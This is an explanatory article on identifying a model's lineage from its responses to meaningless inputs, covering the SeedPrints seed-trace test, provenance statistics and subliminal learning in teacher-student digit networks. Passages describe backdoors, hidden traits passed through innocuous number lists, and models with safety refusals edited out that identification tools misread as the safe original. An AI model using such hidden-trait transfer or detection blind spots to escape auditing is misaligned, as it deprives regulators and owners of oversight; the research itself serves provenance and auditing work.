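# What a model's answers to meaningless inputs reveal about its training and lineage

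## What counts as a meaningless input, and what a test of origin needs

Model fingerprinting identifies an AI model from traits it already has, either in its internal numbers or in its answers. Some fingerprinting methods use meaningless inputs, which contain no task or content to respond to, such as a string of random tokens, an image of pure noise, an empty conversation, or a request to pick any number. Such an input contributes almost nothing, so any pattern in the output must come largely from the model and its settings. Researchers have used these patterns to work out which older model a new one descends from, which model a paid service runs, and how someone altered a model after its release.

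Much of the interest in tests of origin is commercial. A leading model can cost over a hundred million dollars to train and almost nothing to copy. In *SoK*, a survey of fingerprinting methods, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) report that fingerprints helped expose a Stanford student group that had plagiarized MiniCPM, a Chinese model. Regulators also have an interest in these tests, as do customers who may pay for one model and receive another.

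### How a model answers anything at all

A language model does not work on letters. A separate program, the tokenizer, first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters, and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary of perhaps 50,000 entries. Li, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Are Born Biased*, set out what happens next in a transformer, the design behind most current language models. The model looks up a vector, a list of numbers, for each token. A stack of layers then reworks these vectors: in each layer an attention step mixes in information from the earlier tokens, and a small network transforms every vector separately. Finally the model multiplies the last vector by a matrix that has one column for each vocabulary entry. The result is a score for every possible next token. These scores are the logits, and a function called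 softmax turns them into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, and T is the temperature, which the operator or user sets. If a vocabulary has three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities are 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0% at temperature 1, and 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6% at temperature 0.5. As the temperature approaches zero, the top token's probability approaches 100%. The software draws one token from the distribution, appends it to the text and repeats the calculation for the next token.

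No step in this arithmetic checks whether the input makes sense. Any list of token numbers yields vectors, and any vectors yield logits. Because the exponential of a finite number is always positive, every token gets some probability, and the probabilities always add up to one. A reply saying that the question was unintelligible is also a sequence of tokens drawn in this way. Even an empty reply comes from drawing the special token that ends a turn.

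The logits depend on the weights, the millions or billions of numbers in the model's matrices. At initialization, a program fills the matrices with random values determined by a single number, the seed. Pretraining then adjusts the weights over an enormous body of text to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of data, for example to turn a model that only continues text into one that follows instructions. Models meant for conversation also learn a chat template, a set of special tokens that mark where the user's and assistant's turns begin. Distillation trains one model to imitate the outputs of another. A model's lineage is the chain of models its weights came from, back to the initial random values.

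A model's history can show in its answers to gibberish because pretraining corrects the model only on the text in its corpus, where random strings are scarce. Its response to them is a by-product that no one designed or corrected. Part of that response may predate training. Li and colleagues found that a newly initialized transformer already strongly favors certain tokens, which vary with the seed, and *SeedPrints* (Tong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) still detected weak traces of that preference after training. *RAFP* (Tsai, Liang and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar argument about fine-tuning, which it says mostly changes how a model handles common language and leaves its behavior on very improbable prompts nearly unchanged. However, the same weights produce both the sensible and the senseless answers, so training on ordinary text does disturb the response to noise, and only experiments can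 show how much of it survives.

### Kinds of meaningless input

The simplest meaningless input is a sequence of tokens, each picked independently and uniformly at random from the vocabulary. Tong and colleagues instead feed the model freshly drawn random vectors in place of the ones it would look up for tokens. They do this because a random token string might, by coincidence or design, contain a piece of the training data, and the model would then reproduce what it had memorized. For a network that classifies images, the equivalent is a picture of random pixels. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, trained such a network to recognize handwritten digits without showing it any digits.

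Optimized gibberish looks just as senseless to a reader, but it isn't random. Tsai and colleagues run a search that swaps tokens in a prompt until a particular model gives a particular response. The resulting prompt is a jumble of Latin, Cyrillic and Chinese fragments. A related kind of input uses tokens that are in the vocabulary but hardly ever occurred in the training text, so training barely changed their vectors.

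A request for a random choice, such as "Name a random number between 1 and 100", is clear English and is meaningless only in the sense that no answer is better than another. A model that followed the instruction would spread its answers evenly, but models favor some answers over others, and the pattern differs between models. At the other extreme, a bare chat template contains no request at all. The examiner sends only the markers that open a turn, and the model continues the text according to its own tendencies.

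One of the cases does not fit the definition because its input is unrelated rather than meaningless. It uses ordinary, meaningful text that has nothing to do with the trait the examiner is looking for, such as the topic of a hidden fine-tune. It belongs with the others because, as with meaningless input, the text cannot be the source of the trait if the trait appears.

### What an examiner may want to know

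The oldest question is whether one model was built from another. Shao and colleagues count a model as derived from another if it inherits a substantial portion of the other's learned parameters, whether through copying, fine-tuning or compression. By that standard, a model that started from random parameters and learned from another's outputs may imitate that model closely without being derived from it. But their benchmark includes distillation among the ways of making a derivative, so the boundary is not clear-cut.

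A customer of a commercial service has a different worry, which is whether the model answering is the one they asked for. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) describes a market in which resellers and aggregators stand between the developer and the client. The client requests a model by name and receives text, with no proof that the named model wrote it. Bruckner cites an audit by Gao and colleagues in which 11 of 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models gave answers statistically incompatible with the weights Meta had published. Establishing a model's ancestry would not resolve this worry, because a provider that quietly serves a smaller model from the same family has still not delivered what the client bought.

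Someone may also want to know whether a model's maker fine-tuned it without disclosing this, and on what data. Reading the training data, if available, may not be enough. Cloud and colleagues told a copy of a model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. When they fine-tuned the original model on only those lists, its preference for owls rose markedly.

Finally, an examiner may know which model they are testing and ask whether its behavior has changed. The cause might be a backdoor, which is a trained behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, or just a new setting. *FLIPS* (Richardeau, Dashyan and colleagues, 2026) considers a regulator who has audited a model and wants to recognize it once it is in use. The regulator audited a specific instance, meaning the exact weights together with the system prompt (standing instructions that the operator places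 before every conversation), the temperature and the numerical precision. Changing any of these can change how safely the model behaves.

A test that is good for one of these purposes can be bad for another. An owner hunting for stolen copies wants a test that gives the same result whatever system prompt the thief has added, but such a test is useless to the regulator. Richardeau and colleagues ran LLMmap, an established identification tool, on models whose safety refusals had been removed by editing the weights. It generally identified them as the original, safe model, which would satisfy an owner but not the regulator.

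Some of these tests are impossible without enough access to the model. Black-box access gives an examiner only text answers, while white-box access gives the weights, the internal activations or the logits. Some papers treat access to logits as a middle level. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025), for example, uses the term gray-box for access that gives more than text but withholds the parameters.

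| Input | Access the test needs |
|---|---|
| Random tokens or vectors | Logits or internal activations of both models; feeding in raw vectors takes the weights |
| Noise images | The numerical outputs of one network, and a second network with the same initialization to train on them |
| Optimized gibberish | Weights of the supposed ancestor, for the search; text answers from the suspect |
| Rarely seen tokens | Text answers at the least; weights help in finding the tokens |
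| Request for a random choice | Text answers from the suspect and from a trusted reference |
| Bare chat template | Control over the exact token sequence, which hosted chat services seldom allow |
| Unrelated text | Internal activations of the model before and after the fine-tune |

### How to read a result

Nearly every test produces a score for how alike two models are, and the examiner declares a match if the score is above a threshold. The true positive rate is the share of related pairs that the examiner declares a match, and the false positive rate is the share of unrelated pairs wrongly declared a match. Lowering the threshold raises both rates.

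Shao and colleagues tested eight fingerprinting methods on 149 model instances. One of them, model equality testing, uses only text and compares samples of it statistically. With the threshold set at a 1% false positive rate, it found 35.6% of the true derivatives. Suppose an examiner applies it to 1,100 models, of which 100 descend from the source. It would correctly flag about 36 of the 100 and wrongly flag about 10 of the other 1,000, so more than a fifth of the 46 flagged models would be false positives. The best method with access to the weights had a true positive rate of 99.2% at the same setting, so it would correctly flag about 99 models but still wrongly flag about 10.

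The AUC, or area under the curve, summarizes performance across all thresholds in one number. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen related pair scores higher than a randomly chosen unrelated pair, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. In the same trial, two methods that read the weights reached 0.994 and 0.995, while the best of the four text-only methods, TRAP, reached 0.712. The AUC can mislead, however. TRAP, which is built on optimized gibberish, scored higher than model equality testing (0.654) but found only 22.7% of the derivatives at the 1% false positive rate. Where a false match means a false accusation of theft, the detection rate at a low false positive rate matters more than the AUC. Some authors instead report the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the false positive and false negative rates are equal.

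A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no association between the two models. Tong and colleagues declare a shared lineage when it falls below 0.01. If their assumptions about how unrelated models behave are correct, about one unrelated pair in a hundred will pass by chance, so an examiner who tests many candidates should expect some false matches. The p-value is not the probability that the models are unrelated, and a small one doesn't show whether the association comes from common ancestry or from something else the two models share.

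Identification can also be closed-set, where the suspect is known to be one of a given set of models, or open-set, where it may be none of them and the test must be able to detect that. The open-set case is the usual one outside the laboratory, and it is much harder. With 32 queries, Richardeau and colleagues picked the right instance out of 237 about 77% of the time when all were on the list. When they left a tenth of the instances off the list, their method flagged 41% of the samples from the omitted instances as unlisted, and only 23% of its flags were correct. Many methods do not attempt open-set identification. As *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) points out, some select the most similar candidate, so they name a parent for every model, even when none of the candidates is its parent.

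### Fingerprints and watermarks

A fingerprint, in the sense used so far, is a pattern the model has without anyone deliberately adding it. A watermark is added on purpose, for example by training the model to give a secret reply to a secret phrase, which amounts to a backdoor with an honest purpose. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs*, distinguish the two by how the examiner verifies the claim. The examiner checks for a watermark with the key that produced it, and identifies a fingerprint by measuring similarity to a reference. The literature uses these terms inconsistently. A well-known technique called "instructional fingerprinting" fine-tunes the model to respond to a trigger, and both Liu and colleagues and Shao and colleagues class it as a watermark.

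Optimized gibberish resembles a watermark in that a secret prompt produces a set reply. But Tsai and colleagues leave the weights unchanged and search for a prompt that already works, so their method is a fingerprint. An owner has to insert a watermark before release, so watermarking cannot help with a model already in circulation, whereas anyone with the necessary access can look for a fingerprint afterwards. A fingerprint is weaker evidence, however, because nobody chose the pattern and an unrelated model might share it. Liu and colleagues accordingly describe conclusions from fingerprints as generally probabilistic, without cryptographic guarantees.

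## Random token sequences and the seed a model started from

Two models can resemble each other because they learned from the same web pages, so resemblance alone is weak evidence that one came from the other. A trace of the random numbers a network held before training would be better evidence, because developers working separately would rarely start from the same ones. Tong and colleagues designed SeedPrints to find such a trace. They use random input because ordinary text mostly brings out what a model has learned. They released a preprint in September 2025 and presented the work at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2026.

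### Favorite tokens in an untrained model

Tong and colleagues took an untrained model built like Meta's Llama 2, initialized with seed 123, and gave it 10,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens, picking each token uniformly at random. After each sequence, they recorded the model's prediction for the next token. The model gave some tokens much more probability than others. These high-probability tokens were the same on different types of graphics processor but changed when the seed changed. The researchers call the tokens with the highest and lowest probabilities identity tokens.

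SeedPrints reports that roughly 20% of the tokens account for the predictions on 80% of the inputs, but this is weaker evidence of a bias toward certain tokens than it seems. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. Drawing 10,000 tokens from it at random with equal probability would miss most of the vocabulary, and about 21% of the vocabulary would still account for 80% of the draws. A better measure is how often the most common prediction comes up. Li and colleagues, all four of whom also worked on SeedPrints, measured this in three untrained model designs. They kept the token vectors and the output matrix fixed and redrew only the weights of the layers in between, so any change in the most common prediction had to come from those layers.

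| Untrained model | Seed | Share of top token, 64-token inputs | Share of top token, 1,024-token inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 design, 12 layers | 42 | 2.60% | 5.20% |
| GPT-2 design, 12 layers | 43 | 3.00% | 6.75% |
| GPT-2 design, 24 layers, 1.2 billion weights | 42 | 3.95% | 6.35% |
| GPT-2 design, 24 layers, 1.2 billion weights | 43 | 5.20% | 10.20% |
| Llama 2 design, 12 layers | 42 | 0.06% | 0.07% |
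| Llama 2 design, 12 layers | 43 | 0.09% | 0.07% |

An even spread would give each token about 0.002% or 0.003% of predictions. The effect is therefore very large in OpenAI's older GPT-2 design, where it grows with model size and input length. In the 1.2-billion-weight model, each seed had a single favorite token across all input lengths. In the small Llama model, the preference is statistically significant but accounts for six to nine predictions in 10,000, and the favorite token changed with input length even with the same seed.

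### Why random weights have favorites

At initialization, the columns of the output matrix, one for each token, are random, about equally long and nearly perpendicular to one another, so no token has an advantage. The model can favor one token only if the final vectors for different inputs all point in a similar direction, closer to that token's column than to the others. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors align, and is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. In a 12-layer GPT-2 model, Li and colleagues found an average cosine similarity of 0.46 between the final vectors of unrelated random inputs. In 76 of the 100 random initializations they checked, the token whose column was closest to the average direction was the one the model predicted most often.

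The shared direction originates in the small network inside each layer. This network multiplies a vector by a random matrix, applies a function called the activation to every number in the result, and multiplies by a second random matrix. The simplest activation is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Take two unrelated inputs. After the first matrix, each is a list of numbers that are negative as often as positive, so when the examiner multiplies the two lists together entry by entry, the products cancel and the cosine similarity is close to zero. After ReLU there are no negative numbers left, and nothing cancels. If the numbers follow a normal distribution with variance σ², the average of ReLU's output is σ/√(2π) and the average of its square is σ²/2, so the expected cosine similarity becomes

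(σ/√(2π))² / (σ²/2) = 1/π ≈ 0.32

The second matrix then turns this common positive part into a vector whose direction depends only on the random weights, which the seed determines. A second round of the same operations raises the similarity to 0.49, and it approaches 1 as more layers are added. With tanh, an activation that treats positive and negative numbers symmetrically, the similarity stays at zero at any depth.

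Attention strengthens the effect. In an untrained model, the attention step gives nearly equal weight to every earlier token, so it roughly averages their vectors, which shrinks their differences and preserves what they share. For sequences of T tokens after one round of ReLU, Li and colleagues derive a similarity of T/(T + π − 1) between the averages of two unrelated sequences, which is 0.98 at 128 tokens. But attention can only strengthen similarity that already exists. A network with only attention layers had a similarity of about 0.0001, and one with only the small networks had 0.25.

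Real models are more complicated. GPT-2's activation, GELU, is almost symmetric for inputs close to zero, so it produces the effect only because an earlier normalization step spreads the inputs out. Llama's activation, SwiGLU, multiplies a lopsided output like ReLU's by a second random projection of the input, which is negative as often as positive. The product averages to zero, which is probably why the small Llama model had such weak favorites.

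### The test, step by step

Training changes a model's predictions so much that the tokens it originally found most likely can't be used to identify it. Tong and colleagues instead look at how a token's probability varies across random inputs. If an untrained model gives an identity token a higher probability after one meaningless sequence than after another, the trained model may retain a slight tendency to do the same. They ran the 10,000 random sequences through the untrained model and through checkpoints saved during its training. For each model and identity token, they ranked the sequences by the token's probability relative to the other identity tokens. The average correlation between the rankings was only about 0.006, but it stayed above chance and stabilized as training continued.

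The full test compares any two models, a base and a suspect.

1. The examiner generates a number of sequences of random vectors and feeds the same ones to both models, in place of the vectors that tokens would have.
2. For each input the examiner records either the logits or the final hidden state, which is the vector that the model would multiply by the output matrix to get the logits. Each position in this output is a dimension.
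3. For each model, the examiner averages every dimension over all the inputs and keeps a fixed number of dimensions with the lowest averages.
4. The examiner discards every dimension that is not on both models' lists.
5. For each input, a softmax over the remaining dimensions turns their values into shares that add up to one.
6. For each remaining dimension, the examiner ranks the inputs by their share in the base model and again by their share in the suspect, and computes Kendall's rank correlation between the two rankings.
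7. The examiner fills two tables of the same size with independent random numbers from a normal distribution, treats them as the outputs of two unrelated models, and computes their correlations in the same way.
8. A one-sided test checks whether the real correlations are higher than those from the random tables. If the p-value is below 0.01, the examiner declares a shared lineage.

Tong and colleagues chose the dimensions with the lowest averages because training raises the score of the correct next token and lowers the scores of all the others. Any given token is rarely the correct one, so they expected the low-scoring dimensions to be steadier. Li and colleagues describe a version that keeps the dimensions with the highest averages and omits the softmax. Yet they report the same hidden-state p-values as the SeedPrints preprint, so it is unclear which procedure produced them.

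Kendall's correlation is simple enough to compute by hand. Suppose that one dimension has these shares on four inputs:

| Input | Share in the base model | Share in the suspect |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| D | 0.40 | 0.06 |

Four inputs make six pairs. A pair is concordant if both models put its two inputs in the same order, and discordant if they disagree. A is lowest in both models, which makes A–B, A–C and A–D concordant. B–D is also concordant, since D is higher in both. But the base model has B above C and the suspect has C above B, so B–C is discordant, and so is C–D. The correlation is the number of concordant pairs minus the number of discordant pairs, divided by the total:

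τ = (4 − 2) / 6 ≈ 0.33

The correlation depends only on the order of the values, so it doesn't matter that the suspect's shares are much smaller than the base model's. This is useful because training can change the scale of a model's outputs. But a correlation of 0.33 from four inputs is worthless as evidence, since nine of the 24 possible orders of the suspect's four values would give a correlation at least as high.

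### How so small a correlation can be detected

With 10,000 inputs there are almost 50 million pairs. A correlation of 0.006 means that about 50.3% of them are concordant and 49.7% are discordant. If two rankings of n inputs are unrelated, Kendall's correlation averages zero and its standard deviation is

√( 2(2n + 5) / (9n(n − 1)) )

For 10,000 inputs, the standard deviation is 0.0067. A correlation of 0.006 for a single token is therefore less than one standard deviation from zero and indistinguishable from chance.

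The trace is detectable because the test uses many tokens or dimensions as well as many inputs. If there are 50 tokens or dimensions (the number Li and colleagues used to track the bias through training) and their errors are independent, the standard deviation of the average correlation falls to 0.0067/√50, or about 0.0009. An average of 0.006 is then more than six standard deviations above zero. With only 100 inputs, the standard deviation of that average would be almost 0.01, and the trace would be indistinguishable from noise. This calculation is somewhat optimistic, because the errors aren't independent when the dimensions are measured on the same inputs and their shares must add up to one.

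### Four seeds, two kinds of further training, and Llama 2's descendants

For the preprint, Tong and colleagues trained 12-layer Llama-style models from four seeds (42, 123, 1000 and 2000). Each model learned from the same 10 billion or so tokens of OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages, in the same order. When they compared each trained model with its own untrained version, every p-value was below the 0.01 threshold. The values ranged from 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ to 0.0028 using hidden states and from 0.001 to 0.0073 using logits, so the highest logit value was not far below the threshold. When they compared an untrained model with one trained from a different seed, the lowest p-value was 0.035, which suggests that training on the same data in the same order had not made the models' responses to noise match.

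Tong and colleagues gave the same task to four existing methods, and none of them connected any trained model with its initialization. Two of these methods compare weights directly. PCS puts each model's weights into one list and computes the cosine similarity of the two lists, and ICS does the same with combinations of weights that stay constant under certain changes to the network. In both, a score above 0.8 counts as a match. PCS gave 0.58 and ICS about 0.19 because training had moved the weights too far. SeedPrints also worked with checkpoints from the middle of training as the base.

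Tong and colleagues next continued training the model from seed 1000 separately on TinyStories, a collection of simple synthetic children's stories, and on The Stack, a collection of program code from GitHub. To create decoys, they gave a model from seed 123 the same further training. SeedPrints identified both true descendants, with p-values of 10⁻⁶⁸ or less, and rejected the decoys. PCS and ICS recognized the descendant trained on stories, with scores above 0.99, but missed the one trained on code, with scores of 0.59 and 0.12. The researchers conclude that these older methods mostly track how similar the training data are. Their results for models in the style of Alibaba's Qwen support this less clearly, since PCS and ICS scored 0.995 and 0.976 on the descendant trained on code.

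The descendant model in this experiment inherited the base model's initial weights and everything it had learned from 10 billion tokens, so the tiny p-values do not measure the trace of the seed alone. Comparing an untrained model with its trained version isolates the seed, and the evidence from that comparison is much weaker.

The same applies to the test on published models, which used the finished 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 as the base and checked five models that Meta or other developers had made from it.

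| Descendant of Llama 2 7B | Further training | SeedPrints p-value | PCS | ICS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-finance | 5 million tokens | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴¹ | 0.998 | 0.995 |
| Vicuna 1.5 | 370 million | 1.5 × 10⁻⁹⁶ | 0.999 | 0.995 |
| WizardMath | 1.8 billion | 4.1 × 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| Meditron | 48 billion | 0.0005 | 1.000 | 0.982 |
| CodeLlama | 500 billion | 0.002 | 0.686 | 0.337 |

CodeLlama, Meta's programming model, was trained on 500 billion further tokens, and its weights no longer resemble Llama 2's closely enough for PCS or ICS to detect the connection. SeedPrints still detects it, but so do REEF, which compares two models' internal representations of the same texts and gave 0.995, and a method that compares the spread of the attention weights from layer to layer, which gave 0.948. The SeedPrints p-value for CodeLlama is also much closer to the significance threshold than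 those for the lightly fine-tuned models. All five suspects are true descendants, so the table doesn't show how often the test would wrongly flag an unrelated model of this size. The LeaFBench benchmark, on which SeedPrints reached an AUC of 0.992, does include unrelated models.

### What a match leaves open

An outsider cannot run SeedPrints on a commercial chatbot, because the test in practice requires the weights of both models, or the cooperation of someone who has them. The two models must also accept vectors of the same length, so the test cannot compare models of different widths.

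The test gives the same shared dimensions and correlations if the examiner swaps the base and the suspect, so a match doesn't show which model came first. It also doesn't distinguish a parent from a sibling. If two companies each fine-tuned Llama 2, their models would match even though neither company had copied from the other. An owner needs other evidence, such as dated checkpoints, to establish who copied from whom.

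Even a common origin would not prove wrongdoing. Programmers often choose the seed themselves and favor certain numbers, especially 42. Two teams that used the same public code, architecture and seed could begin with identical weights without having been in contact. Tong and colleagues note that initialization seeds have no clear copyright status.

There is more reason to doubt the baseline than the rest of the method. SeedPrints uses tables of random numbers in place of real unrelated models, because training enough of those models would cost too much. Li and colleagues checked this substitute on about 2,500 pairs of untrained models with different seeds, and the correlations followed a normal distribution centered on zero, as the method assumes. Because the check used only untrained models, it cannot rule out that two models with different seeds might respond to noise in related ways once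 both have learned English.

The preprint's decoys suggest that the random tables are an imperfect substitute. If the baseline were right, the p-values for unrelated pairs would be spread evenly between 0 and 1. With logits, the decoy trained on TinyStories had a p-value of 1.000, and in the Qwen-style experiment the decoy trained on code had 0.999. Values so close to 1 should be as rare as values close to 0. They show that the correlations between these unrelated models were consistently lower than those between the random tables. The error is harmless here because it makes a false accusation less likely, but it could go the other way in other tests.

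In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues also test whether two models started from independent random weights, but they obtain exact p-values without having to guess how unrelated models behave. Their test relies on the fact that a network's hidden units can change places without affecting what it computes. If the training procedure treats all the units alike, every ordering of them was equally likely, so the examiner can shuffle the units to produce many copies of a model that are all as probable as the original. When the two models are independent, the original should resemble the second model no more than the shuffled copies do. If it resembles the second model more than any of 999 shuffled copies does, the p-value is 1 in 1,000. The p-values are exact only under certain assumptions about how the developers initialized and trained their models, and the test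 needs the weights.

It is also an open question whether these results hold at larger scale. The experiments that isolate the seed used 12-layer models trained on about 10 billion tokens, far fewer than a commercial model is trained on, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that they tested no model with more than 7 billion weights. In their ICLR abstract, Tong and colleagues describe SeedPrints as robust in further tests on large-scale pretraining runs.

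### Traces of the seed in ordinary text

The seed also affects what a model writes in response to normal prompts. In *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025) gave models the first 50 characters of a web page and let them continue the text. They trained two classifiers to identify which model wrote each sample, using up to a million samples per model. One was a small transformer, and the other only counted words and word pieces. On six public models from different developers, the transformer was right 85.0% of the time, compared with 16.7% for guessing.

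Most of that difference comes from the training data. To see what else contributed, Suzuki and colleagues trained their own models on the same 100 billion tokens. The classifiers then had to tell apart three of these models at once, so guessing would be right 33.3% of the time.

| What differed between the three models | Word counts | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Size (0.5, 1 or 3 billion weights) | 39.0% | 55.6% |
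| Learning rate | 39.4% | 49.4% |
| Weight decay, a setting that keeps weights small | 37.9% | 43.0% |
| Seed, which set both initial weights and data order | 44.5% | 46.1% |
| Initial weights only | 38.0% | 39.9% |

Models that differed only in their initial weights were distinguishable, but only just. Changing the order of the training data had a larger effect on word frequencies. When Suzuki and colleagues continued training to a trillion tokens, models that differed only in initial weights or only in data order became harder to tell apart. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (2025) reports that larger models become alike again faster in the later stages of training, while small ones never really do. It also reports that models become alike sooner on frequent words than on rare ones.

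This is compatible with SeedPrints, where the correlation with the initial weights leveled off instead of vanishing, because SeedPrints measured responses to random vectors rather than to text. Models that learn from the same web pages should come to continue such pages in similar ways. But training barely corrects their responses to random vectors, so a small remnant of the initial weights can survive in those responses after it has become hard to find in the text.

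A text classifier is practical because it needs only the model's answers. But it requires a large set of labeled samples from every candidate, and telling two models apart does not show whether they are related, since even closely related models can be distinguishable. In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) could distinguish distilled models, and even variants of a single base model made with LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small set of additional weights. Their accuracy dropped when they altered the wording and surface style of the texts, but a substantial part of the signal remained.

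## Noise images and what a student network learns from them

SeedPrints finds a trace of a network's starting weights in its response to noise. Later training also changes that response, and a second network that learns to imitate it can pick up some of what the first network learned. Cloud and colleagues call this effect subliminal learning. They are best known for the owl experiment with language models, but they also demonstrated the effect in a small network that reads handwritten digits.

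### A student that never receives a digit

A digit classifier takes the pixels of an image and produces ten scores, called class logits, one for each digit from 0 to 9. Cloud and colleagues added three auxiliary outputs with no assigned meaning. They trained one copy of the network, the teacher, to classify digits, using only the ten class logits. They then trained a second copy, the student, which started from the same random weights as the teacher, to reproduce the teacher's auxiliary outputs on images of random pixels. The student's training included no digits, labels or class logits, yet it classified more than half of a set of real digits correctly, compared with about 10% for guessing.

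Kitkana and Arora (2026) repeated the experiment with 100 different seeds in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*. Their network had two hidden layers of 256 units. The teacher trained on 50,000 images from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and the student trained on 60,000 noise images. The students averaged 55.3% accuracy on real digits, but individual runs ranged from 26.3% to 76.0%, so the strength of the effect depends heavily on the seed.

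The auxiliary outputs carry information about digits because they are computed from the same hidden layers as the class logits. Training the teacher changes these hidden layers, which changes the auxiliary outputs even though the weights leading to them from the last hidden layer stay fixed. To match the teacher's auxiliary outputs, the student has to change its own hidden layers in a similar way. This also improves the student's class logits, even though the weights that produce them from the last hidden layer keep their random starting values.

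*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports the most useful controls, which used a network with one hidden layer and 20 auxiliary outputs.

| Student | Accuracy on real digits |
|---|---|
| Same starting weights as the teacher | 75.16% |
| Same start, no training on noise | 8.37% |
| Different starting weights | 9.52% |
| Same start, training only the auxiliary output weights | 8.37% |
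| Same start, training only the hidden layer | 73.11% |

The student with different starting weights imitated a trained teacher but learned nothing about digits, so it could not use whatever information about them the teacher's outputs contained.

### The one-step argument

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem about why a common start helps. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, give a compact version. Write the shared starting weights as one long list, θ₀, and let Δ be the change that training made to the teacher's weights. Let J be the Jacobian, a table that records how much each auxiliary output on each noise image changes when each weight changes slightly. If Δ is small, the teacher's auxiliary outputs have changed by about JΔ. The student is still at θ₀, so JΔ is also the gap it has to close. One step of gradient descent on the squared gap, with step size η, changes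 the student's weights by

δ = η Jᵀ J Δ

The inner product of two lists of numbers is positive if they point in broadly the same direction and negative if they point in opposite ones. For the teacher's change and the student's step, it is

Δ · δ = η ‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

Because a sum of squares can't be negative, the student's step never points away from the teacher. It points at least partly towards the teacher unless training left the teacher's outputs on noise unchanged.

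Suppose that the teacher also took only one small step, of size ε, down the gradient of its digit loss L. Then Δ = −ε∇L, and the student's step changes the digit loss by about

∇L · δ = −(η/ε) ‖JΔ‖² ≤ 0

So the student gets better at digits, or at least does not get worse. The derivation does not depend on what the images show, so noise works as well as any other input, provided that JΔ is not zero.

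The argument assumes that the student and teacher start from identical weights, and that steps are small enough for outputs to change in proportion to the change in weights. If the student starts from different weights, the gap it has to close includes the difference between two unrelated random networks, and its Jacobian differs from the teacher's. Its first step then has no guaranteed relation to Δ, so transfer is not guaranteed, but it is not ruled out either.

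### What happens over many steps

Because the theorem covers only one of the hundreds of steps in real training, Kitkana and Arora measured whether the gradient for copying the auxiliary outputs agreed with the gradient for classifying digits throughout the student's training. The two gradients had a positive cosine similarity on 78% of steps, but their average similarity was only 0.0075. For comparison, two random directions in a network of this size, about 270,000 weights, would typically have a similarity of about 0.002 in magnitude.

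The agreement between the two gradients is small, but it is responsible for the students learning digits. Kitkana and Arora trained the students again, removing the part of the copying gradient that pointed along the digit gradient whenever the two agreed. The students matched the auxiliary outputs just as well as before, but their accuracy on digits fell to 10.1%.

Li, Ying and colleagues explain the same effect through predictions instead of weights. They ask how one training step on a noise image changes the student's class logits for a digit image. If teacher and student share a start and each takes one step, the change is approximately

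η η_T M Mᵀ (−g), with M = W_z K W_hᵀ

Here η and η_T are the step sizes of the student and teacher, and −g is the change in the class logits that would reduce the teacher's loss fastest. W_z and W_h are the weights that turn the last hidden layer into class logits and auxiliary outputs, respectively. The kernel K measures how much a weight update on the noise image also changes the hidden layer's response to the digit. A matrix of the form M Mᵀ can shrink or turn a vector but never reverse it, so the class logits cannot move against the correct label.

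This account makes two predictions that the theorem does not. The first is that a student with few auxiliary outputs should learn less, because W_h lets little through. Accuracy did rise steeply as Li, Ying and colleagues added outputs, before levelling off between five and ten outputs. The second is that the student should learn most from inputs that are as varied as possible, because K then covers many directions in the hidden layer. Random pixels did teach the student more about digits than real digit images did. The account is less secure when training lasts many steps, because further terms appear in the formula. Li, Ying and colleagues argue that these terms average out over time, and Kitkana and Arora's measurements are consistent with that argument but do not prove it.

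Transfer also weakens if the teacher moves too far from the starting weights it shares with the student. Zhang and Chen varied the teacher's learning rate and found that the student's accuracy first rose, because a better teacher gives a clearer signal, and then fell as the teacher's weights moved beyond the region where the linear approximation holds. In another test, a teacher that classified both digits and clothing learned to confuse trousers with sandals, and the student copied only the teacher's digit logits on digit images. Small convolutional networks, a common design for images, passed on almost none of the confusion. A narrow ordinary network passed on about 41% of it, and wider ones passed on less. Checking only a network's outputs for its intended task can therefore miss a change that its spare outputs on noise would reveal.

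### Which weights have to match

Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Through Noise*, found that a student can learn from a teacher without sharing all of the teacher's starting weights. They randomly redrew some of the student's weights before training. When they redrew both hidden layers, the student learned less efficiently, but it still learned if there were enough auxiliary outputs. Redrawing the weights that lead to the auxiliary outputs severely disrupted learning, and redrawing those that lead to the class logits left accuracy at chance regardless of the number of auxiliary outputs. When the teacher and student shared output weights, even a convolutional student could learn from a teacher with a different architecture.

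A network with a single adjustable weight w shows why. For an input x, its class output is 2wx and its auxiliary output is 3wx. If training moves the teacher's w from 1 to 1.1, the teacher's auxiliary output on a noise input of 0.5 is 1.65. A student with the same output weights can reproduce this value only by setting w to 1.1, wherever it started, so its class output then matches the teacher's too. But a student whose auxiliary output is −3wx has to set w to −1.1 to match the teacher on noise, which gives its class output the opposite sign from the teacher's.

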